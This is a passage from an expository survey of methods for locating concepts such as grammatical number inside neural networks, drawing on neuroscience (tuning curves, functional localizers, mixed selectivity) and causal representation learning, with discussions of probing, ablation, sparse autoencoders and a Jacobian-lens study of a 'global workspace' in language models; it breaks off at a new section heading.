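# Methods from neuroscience and causal representation learning for locating concepts in neural networks

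## What it means to locate a concept in a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it tries to locate concepts. A concept is any property that a person can name and vary. Locating one means finding which of the network's internal numbers change with it, and whether those numbers affect what the network does. Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem in brains for decades by recording from neurons, damaging them and stimulating them. Causal representation learning, a younger branch of machine learning, approaches the problem mathematically, by studying when hidden variables can be recovered from data and what stays ambiguous however much data there is.

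A small fact of English grammar makes a good test case. A present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, so "the dog chases" is right and "the dog chase" is wrong. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of agreement in language models, lists what a model has to do to get this right. It must detect the number of the subject and of the verb, store that information across the words in between, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. Nouns of the opposite number that stand between the two make the job harder. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) tests models on sets like this one:

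| Sentence | Grammatical |
| --- | --- |
| The farmer near the clerks knows many people | yes |
| The farmer near the clerks know many people | no |
| The farmers near the clerk know many people | yes |
| The farmers near the clerk knows many people | no |

A model passes only if it gives the right verb the higher probability in both the singular and the plural version. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get both wrong. Both versions are needed because a model that always favoured "know" would get one of them right. But passing doesn't show where the model represents the grammatical number of "farmer", or whether it does so in any particular place.

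### Layers, activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings information from other positions into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector by itself. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For agreement, only the relative probabilities of "knows" and "know" matter.

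The activation at a layer is the vector that the network computes there for a given input. Each activation is a function of the one before, aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where fₗ is the computation that layer l performs. In the base version of BERT, an older language model used in much of the research on agreement, each activation holds 768 numbers per token. Each of those numbers is a unit, the counterpart of a single recorded neuron. A direction is a line through the space of all possible activations, and reading an activation along it means multiplying each unit by a fixed weight and adding the results: v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … A subspace extends this idea to several dimensions.

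A layer can encode a concept along a direction even when no single unit separates the concept's values. Suppose a layer has only two units. Three singular subjects give the activations (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and three plural subjects give (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5). No threshold on either unit separates singular from plural, but the second activation minus the first is +1 for every singular subject and −1 for every plural one. Grammatical number therefore varies along the direction with weights −1 and 1, and a researcher who examined the units one at a time would miss it.

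*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) started from roughly the hypothesis that some layer of BERT has a low-dimensional "number subspace" in which a flat boundary separates singular from plural. Manipulating that encoding predictably changed how accurately BERT conjugated verbs. The encoding was at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, especially in sentences with more than one cue to the subject's number. A claim about where a model represents number therefore needs to specify at least a layer, a position in the sentence, and a direction or subspace.

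### Five claims that share one sentence

"Represents" is harder to define. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the histories of neuroscience and interpretability together and distinguishes several things that finding a representation might establish.

In the least demanding sense, locating a concept means being able to read it out from the network's activations. For example, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell singular from plural subjects by their activations, and the probe works on new sentences. Neuroscientists call this decoding. It doesn't show whether any part of the network uses the same information. Hu and colleagues point out that in human vision, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise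 it.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Supporting it requires changing the information and checking whether the model's choice of verb form changes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) did this for BERT, treating the subject as the cue and the verb as the target. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the study confirmed that BERT's vectors contain grammatical number, erased it at different layers, and measured the damage to subject-verb agreement. The review considers such studies preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features, which seems about right.

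Showing that a network uses a component doesn't establish what the component does. Suppose ablating (removing) a component at layer 6 ruins agreement. The component might store the subject's number, copy it from the subject's position to the verb's, or suppress the number of "clerks". It might also do something more general that agreement happens to depend on, such as telling nouns from verbs. These accounts lead to different predictions. If the component copies number, ablating it should leave number readable at "farmer" but not at the verb. If it suppresses distracting nouns, ablating it shouldn't affect sentences without them. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation first, then derive what should and shouldn't change. They use the zebra finch to warn that interventions can mislead. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, whereas a permanent lesion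 causes a deficit from which the bird recovers, because the sudden intervention also upsets circuits downstream. Ablation can mislead in networks in a similar way, since later components partly compensate when a researcher ablates an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention step), and they do so more on some inputs than on others.

The next step is to work out how the roles fit together. Hu and colleagues give the example of the premotor cortex in mice that must wait before moving. During the wait, activity in both hemispheres predicts what the mouse will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The hemispheres were partly redundant modules, and either could restore the other, which silencing only one could not have shown. Similarly, if a language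 model had two routes from subject to verb, each sufficient on its own, ablating one at a time would make both look unimportant.

Finally, a finding may not generalise to other settings, such as sentences with relative clauses, a larger model, or the same architecture retrained from different random weights. The part that does generalise can be more abstract than the original finding. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. They report a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions from a large dictionary. Across independently trained autoencoders, individual directions were unstable, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

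For all five claims, the result depends partly on the method of measurement, and the choice to look for a unit, a direction or a circuit is itself a hypothesis that can be wrong. The two-unit example has a counterpart in the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode task variables from the population after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for them. The scheme separates the questions well, but Hu and colleagues set no threshold for how much evidence is enough to answer any of them.

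### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to show which experiments can answer which questions. In the table, h is the activation at some layer and y is the verb form to which the model gives the higher probability.

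| Level | Question about subject number | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Does h predict whether the subject is plural? | Number is decodable at this layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | If an experimenter sets h to a new value, does the distribution of y change? | Changing h here changes agreement, on the sentences tested | Whether this is the only pathway, and whether the result carries over to other sentences |
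| Counterfactual | For this very sentence, would the model have favoured "know" if h had been different? | A statement about one run of the model | Any statement about other sentences |

Pearl's notation distinguishes the first two. The association question concerns p(y | h), the probability of y among cases where h has a given value. The intervention question concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y when we set h to h′ and let the rest of the computation run. These can differ because an earlier layer might compute a property that affects both h and the verb. In that case, h could predict the verb accurately even though setting h to a new value had no effect on the verb. Evidence at one level therefore can't by itself answer a question at a higher level.

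The third level is contentious. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions of the particular case from what happened, change the variable, and recompute with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching (replacing activations from one input with those from another) performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. They list as an open problem when patching and proper counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models. The two seem to coincide for activations. A network's forward pass usually has no hidden randomness, since the input and weights determine every number in it, so rerunning the same sentence with one activation replaced gives an exact answer about that activation. This argument doesn't extend to concepts, because a counterfactual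 such as "if the subject had been plural" doesn't specify what else should change, for example whether the trace of the final "s" on "farmers" should change too. Researchers have to choose what to hold fixed, since the network's equations don't determine this.

An estimand, another term from the same paper, is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it perfectly. The question "Does layer 6 represent number?" doesn't specify an estimand. One possible estimand is how accurately a linear probe can read subject number from layer 6 on sentences of a given type. Another is how much the log-probability of "knows" minus that of "know" changes on average when an experimenter replaces the number component of the activation with its value from a sentence with a plural subject. Both are reasonable to measure, but a high value for the first doesn't imply a high value for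 the second.

An equivalence class is the set of answers that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the subject's number on sentences like "The farmer knows" and "The farmers know". The subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a probe that reads the number of either will score the same. The farmer-and-clerks sentences separate these two possibilities in a test of behaviour, but not with a probe. The other noun in those sentences always has the opposite number, so a probe could read the number of "clerks", reverse it, and score perfectly on the number of "farmer". Ruling this out requires a set that pairs both singular and plural subjects with both "clerk" and "clerks". Joshi and colleagues make the general point with sentiment and topic, which nobody can separate without seeing one vary while the other stays fixed.

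A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and assumptions determine it, up to a stated equivalence class. A large class can be enough for some uses. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a representation in which the two groups remain linearly separable. They suggest that steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output, needs the right subspace, and that editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates.

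### A pilot audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers claims more than the experiments support. They gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026, two scores from 1 to 3, one for the level of evidence the method can provide and one for the level the wording suggests. Probing counts as level 1, and ablation, patching and steering count as level 2. For wording, "is decodable from" is level 1, "mediates" is level 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" are level 3. A claim has a gap when its wording scores higher than its method.

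The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples that guided the scoring, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including a new run of Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims again from a fixed prompt.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims, which typically described patching results in the language of complete mechanisms. It was two levels for 12.4% of claims, which typically reported a probe's result as what "the model encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 0.64, and applied papers had the lowest, 0.35.

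These figures are less precise than they look. Agreement among the seven models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, against a target of 0.6 that the team had set beforehand. For the annotators' confidence in their own scores, it was 0.11, close to chance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for one model to 66% for another. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims when it worked from the fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in its supervised session. Excluding gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the headline figure to 47.0%.

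The rate also depends heavily on how "encodes" is scored. Joshi and colleagues' scoring rules put the word at level 3, but their checklist for practitioners, in the same paper, lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist, a probing study that says "encodes" has no gap. The scoring also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". The rate isn't evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite it as such. The disagreement among the scoring models is perhaps more useful. All seven gave the same wording score to only 34.4% of the claims, so a reader who sees "encodes" in an abstract can't tell from the verb what kind of experiment supports the claim.

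### What the two fields lend, and where brains differ

Interpretability researchers can borrow experiments from neuroscience and, maybe more usefully, learn from its long record of how those experiments mislead. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many interpretability studies for finding a component with a causal effect and calling it a mechanism without saying what the component does. It proposes that researchers ask of every method how likely it would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism was absent. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. Both papers draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one has to explain an information-processing system at several levels: what it computes, by what procedure,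 and in what physical parts. The second paper illustrates these levels with subject-verb agreement. "The model completes sentences grammatically" describes what the model computes, "it finds the subject, then the subject's number, then the matching verb" describes the procedure, and "this set of neurons encodes the number of the subject" describes the parts. Finding such neurons doesn't establish that the model follows that procedure.

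Causal representation learning contributes theorems rather than experiments. It usually assumes that hidden variables c produce the observed data x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and looks for conditions under which x determines c up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Without extra assumptions or richer data, there is generally no guarantee that it does. When there is a guarantee, it can establish that a direction is the only one compatible with the data and assumptions, but not that the model uses that direction in any computation.

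Brains and networks differ a good deal as things to experiment on. He and colleagues set out several of the contrasts below.

| | Brain | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | A sample of neurons, within technical and ethical limits | Every activation, for any input |
| Repeating a trial | Neurons can respond differently to identical trials | The same weights and input give the same activations, unless someone adds noise |
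| Comparison for a lesion | Other animals, or the same one beforehand | An exact copy of the network, intact |
| Swapping in the state from another input | Often infeasible | Routine |
| Parts known in advance | Anatomical regions, cell types, chemistry | Layers and attention heads, with units of one kind inside a layer |
| What individuals share | Evolution and development | Architecture and often training data, but not the random starting weights |

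In the upper rows, the network has a large advantage over the brain, at least for researchers who have the weights. Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface lack most of these advantages. In the last two rows, the brain has the advantage. An anatomist can look for the same region in a second animal or a related species, whereas unit 412 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 412 in the next. He and colleagues add that if brains learn by more local rules, they may end up more modular, and their functions may then be easier to locate than a network's. Vilas and colleagues mention proposals to explain brains partly through their evolution, and doubt that this approach transfers easily to artificial systems.

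Complete access doesn't remove every obstacle. Keller and Eisenmann note that people understand a language model's hardware and its matrix multiplications very well and still fail to predict much of what it can do. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, a sceptical essay on the exchange of methods between the two fields, cites results showing that fully understanding circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even ablating every subset of attention heads is infeasible, since the base version of BERT has 144 heads and so about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A researcher who wants to know how BERT handles "farmer" and "clerks" can test only a tiny fraction of them and needs some idea of what she is looking for before she starts.

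## Finding units and directions that respond to a concept

Researchers can narrow the search before intervening by varying the concept, recording every unit's activity, and keeping the units whose activity changes with the concept. Neuroscientists also started this way, and they have had more time to discover the method's problems.

### Tuning curves and selectivity

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Many of the neurons fired strongly for a bar or edge at one angle and hardly at all for others. To draw a neuron's tuning curve, an experimenter rotates the bar in small steps, keeps its length, brightness and position fixed, and plots the average response against the angle. The peak gives the preferred angle, and the width shows how far from it the neuron still responds. The experimenter fixes the other properties because,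 if the upright bars were also the brightest, a neuron that responded only to brightness would produce the same curve.

Grammatical number has two values in English, so a unit's tuning curve for number is just two points, and a single index can summarise it:

s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ is the average response to the preferred value and r₂ is the average response to the other value or values. A unit that averages 6 on sentences with plural subjects and 2 on matched sentences with singular subjects has s = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score would be 1 if the unit responded only to plural subjects and 0 if it responded equally to both.

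The index suits firing rates, which can't be negative. It breaks down for the many units in a language model that can take negative values. For example, averages of 1 and −0.9 give s = 19. The index also ignores scatter, so a unit with s = 0.5 may vary so much from sentence to sentence that grammatical number explains little of its activity.

### Curves and objects in image networks

*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, applied tuning curves from neuroscience to units in the image classifier InceptionV1. Earlier work had suggested that some of these units responded to curved edges. To test this, the team drew synthetic curves and varied their radius and orientation separately. They also rotated photographs that excited a given unit. As a photograph turned, that unit's response weakened and the response of another curve unit, tuned to the next orientation, grew stronger.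 In a follow-up, the group worked out from the weights how the network builds these units, then set weights by hand to make working copies.

That kind of study takes months for a handful of units. *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, covered many more units in less depth. It used images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each object, part, material, texture or colour. For each unit, the method marks the image regions where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the labelled regions for every concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit's active regions cover 300 pixels, the dogs cover 900, and 200 pixels belong to both, the score is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold because two regions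 of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area.

As a control, they also rotated a layer's activation space at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation destroys no information, but far fewer of the new units matched a concept. In that network, the original units were therefore better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions. This gives some support to unit-by-unit searches in image classifiers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. It gives less support to searching individual coordinates of the vector that passes between a language model's layers, because the architecture hardly distinguishes those coordinates from any other set of axes.

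### The functional localizer

A brain region with a given function sits in slightly different places in different people. Neuroscientists therefore often locate it in each person with a functional localizer, a short experiment that finds the tissue responding more to one kind of stimulus than to a matched alternative. The location of a function also varies when a neural network is retrained, so localizers suit networks too. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer for the brain's language areas to language models.

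The method starts with two sets of stimuli that differ mainly in the function of interest. The team used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Because tokenizers break non-words into more pieces than real words, the team cut every item to at most twelve tokens.

The next step is a test for every unit at the output of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all. For each one, Welch's t-test compares the two sets:

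t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the mean activation on a set, s the standard deviation and n the number of items. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Then t is about 3.3. A unit that averages 0.5 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets about 5.5. It ranks higher although its difference is smaller, because it is more consistent.

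The researchers then rank the units by t and keep the top ones, at most 1% of the total in the language experiments, or 1,310 units in this model. A ranking has a top 1% even if none of the units respond to the contrast, and chance alone would put roughly 65 of 131,072 such units above t = 3.3. The last step is therefore to test the selected units on stimuli that were not used to select them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on new sentences and non-words, scrambled real words, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Averaged over ten models, the units' response pattern resembled that of the human language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. The units also responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters. Randomly chosen units had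 a different response pattern.

### What ablating the selected units did

The held-out test shows that the selectivity is real. AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested whether the models depended on these units by ablating them and comparing the damage with the average damage from ablating three random sets of the same number of units. The ten models ranged from GPT-2 Large to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. SyntaxGym contains grammar tests like the farmer-and-clerks example, BLiMP contains pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is acceptable, and GLUE tests broader language understanding. The table shows the published scores, in per cent, averaged over the ten models.

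| Units ablated | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.125%, language-selective | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 0.125%, random | 80.4 | 82.5 | 56.2 |
| 1%, language-selective | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| 1%, random | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

Individual models varied considerably around the averages. In Gemma-2B, ablating 46 units lowered the SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the top 0.125% of units did not change the score, and ablating the top 1% lowered it to 54%. But at 1%, ablating language-selective units reduced performance more than ablating random ones in every model, on all three benchmarks.

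So these units matter, but it is less clear that they are *language* units. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas often keep their arithmetic and general reasoning, but the models showed no such separation. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", and AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a model in this state can't do any task given in words. Removing units that keep the whole activation vector in a workable range would produce the same result. The control doesn't rule this out, because the random units matched the selected ones in number but not in layer or typical activation size.

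The team also used the units to predict brain scans of people reading. Language-selective units predicted the scans better than random units when the team used very few of either. Once they used 0.5% of a model's units, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The same method worked less well for other abilities. For reasoning, the localizer contrasted hard arithmetic (151 + 192) with easy arithmetic (7 + 15), following a standard way of finding the brain's "multiple demand" network, which is active in difficult tasks of many kinds. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, it contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph or record. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units for each in ten instruction-tuned models. They report a specialised reasoning network in three and a specialised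 theory-of-mind network in four. Some of the scores, in per cent correct:

| Model and test | Intact | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, mathematics | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, false beliefs | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
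| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

Phi-3.5-Mini's mathematics result is what we would expect from a specialised network. LLaMA-2-13B also counts among the three successes for reasoning, but the intact model scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing on these four-choice questions, so it had little ability to lose. Without the random control, several of these drops would have looked like evidence of specialised units. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, ablating random units did as much harm as ablating the "reasoning" units, and on false beliefs it did far more harm than ablating the "theory-of-mind" units.

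The localizer may do better with narrower contrasts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies a similar approach to grammar, and its title states the main finding. If that holds, a unit that researchers select for its response to subject-verb agreement in "the farmers know" may also respond to agreement between "these" and "farmers", so a study that tested only subject-verb agreement would label the unit too narrowly.

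### Why single units mislead

All of these methods examine one unit at a time, and a unit can carry information about a concept without being selective for it. Take subject number and sentence type, and three imaginary units:

| Sentence | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular subject, statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject, statement | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Singular subject, question | 0 | 1 | 4 |
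| Plural subject, question | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Unit A responds only to the subject's number. Unit B responds to both number and sentence type, and the two effects add. Unit C averages 2 for both singular and plural subjects, so its selectivity index is 0 and a localizer would discard it. But if we know whether the sentence is a question, we can tell the subject's number exactly from unit C.

Neuroscientists say that units like B and C have mixed selectivity, which is linear in B and nonlinear in C. Units like A and B, however many there are, place the four kinds of sentence on a flat plane. A weighted sum of their activities can separate plural from singular, but it can't separate plural statements and singular questions from the other two kinds. With unit C added, the four points no longer lie on one plane, so a weighted sum can separate them into any two groups. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues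 (2013) found many neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons' activity spanned fewer dimensions, which suggests that nonlinear mixing helped the monkeys do the task.

A unit's selectivity is also a weak guide to its importance. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a weak predictor of how much the network's overall accuracy depended on it. Hu and colleagues' review cites 2026 work by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the same conclusion, though Ratan Murty also co-wrote the review. Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that ablating a single unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped predict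 which units mattered for a given class.

This is consistent with the language-network result, because AlKhamissi and colleagues removed a thousand selective units together rather than testing whether the most selective unit matters most. Their result doesn't support claims about any single one of those units.

The label given to a unit can be an artefact of the dataset used to find it. Researchers usually name a unit by collecting the sentences that activate it most and seeing what they share. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using sentences from several datasets. A unit's top sentences within one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. The team attributed this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and partly to the narrowness of any one dataset.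 The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and what they share depends on what the dataset contains. The team saw the same effect for combinations of units, so studying directions instead of single units doesn't avoid the problem.

### From units to directions

There are still good reasons to look for directions instead of units. A network that represents more concepts than it has units can't have a separate unit for each concept, but it can represent each one as a direction. These directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. The remaining problem is finding the directions without knowing the concepts in advance.

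Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) asked why neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of basic patterns. They started with random patterns and adjusted them so that each sum came close to its patch and only a few weights were far from zero. The patterns turned into small oriented edges, much like the stimuli that excite the neurons, although nothing in the procedure specified edges. Edges emerged because natural images are easy to describe with a few edges at a time.

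A sparse autoencoder does the same for a network's activations. In its standard form, it turns an activation a into a list of coefficients f and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient is negative. The vectors d₁, d₂ and so on form the dictionary, which usually holds many more directions than the activation has units. Training adjusts everything except a to minimise

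‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

over a large number of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Each d has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

For example, suppose two units have the activation (3, 4), the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 0.1. The first two directions reconstruct the activation exactly with coefficients 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third reconstructs it alone with a coefficient of 5 and a penalty of 0.5, so the objective is lower. The objective is lowest with a coefficient of 4.95, which introduces a small error but reduces the total to 0.4975. The penalty therefore makes coefficients systematically too small, and later versions of the method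 change it to avoid this.

The output is a dictionary of directions and, for each activation, a short list of which directions are active and how strongly. People or other language models name the directions afterwards, usually from the top-activating examples, so the names are subject to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. The objective favors short descriptions of the activations without considering what the network does with them, so the network may never use the directions it finds. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these directions are easier to interpret than single units, but they stress that the decomposition isn't unique, as the unstable directions in retrained autoencoders already suggested. Autoencoders can also find interpretable-looking directions in networks with random weights.

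### Choosing directions by what they do

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes its definition from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. Such information has several testable properties, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for a set of representations with these properties in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

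They began with one property, that a person can put the information into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they wanted the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The team computed it between the activation h at layer ℓ and position t and the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′, and averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

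J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. The averaging in J_ℓ is meant to remove effects specific to a single context. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens and define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, typically at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients. These sums have the same form as a sparse autoencoder's output, but the dictionary is derived from the directions' effects on what the model writes, and each direction is already labeled with its token.

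They then tested for the property they started with and four others, mostly by swapping one token's direction for another's during a computation. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can report it | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby. Across categories, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
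| Instructions can summon it | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the lens readout in several layers |
| Reasoning runs through it | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6. Such swaps gave the predicted answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions |
| Many operations can use it | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | The answers change to match. Over 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
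| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" for a passage in Spanish | The model calls the passage French and names Victor Hugo as an author in its language, but still continues it in Spanish |

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the reporting result is close to guaranteed, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. Concept vectors that they built without the lens provide better evidence. They recorded activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping that part brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder at the same strength. When the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers,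 the remainder's effect fell to zero. In two-step reasoning, the rates were 61% for the part inside and 28% for the remainder, and blocking re-entry reduced the 28% to 6%. Anyone who looked for these concepts where the activations varied most would have found mainly the part that the model wasn't using for the answer.

A swap might also work because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to represent the spider before it computes the number of legs. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a band of layers, left performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions almost intact. Removing them over the widest band reduced multi-step reasoning performance to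 nearly zero.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Swaps of number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or along directions that the lens misses. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, which might mean that those layers hold nothing of this kind or that the lens fails there. The last row of the table also has a conceptual problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks bypass the J-space by definition.

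Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, assess the comparison with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the result a landmark, but find several parts of the brain's workspace missing or in doubt. A transformer largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace. Twenty-five active concepts also seems like a lot compared with the three or four items that human working memory holds. A later experiment narrowed that gap by showing that only about six words from a list of unrelated words were present at once. Dehaene and Naccache also expected concepts to enter the workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that marks conscious access in people. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early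 layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations jumped to one country or the other. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no units of its own. Its directions are made up of the same units that represent everything else, so a localizer that tests units one at a time can't isolate it.

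The lens can also miss a concept that the model uses but isn't preparing to output as a word. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens readout. It appeared only when the model was asked what part of speech would come next. The same limitation probably applies to the farmer and clerks example. The model needs the subject's number to choose between "knows" and "know", but it has no reason to prepare to output the word "plural", so the lens may well show nothing about number.

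## Reading concepts from activity patterns

A probe trained on sentences labelled singular or plural can test for grammatical number whether or not the model is about to mention it, and can combine many units that each carry little information. Neuroscientists have decoded brain recordings this way since the early 2000s and call the method multivariate pattern analysis.

### Decoding brains and probing networks

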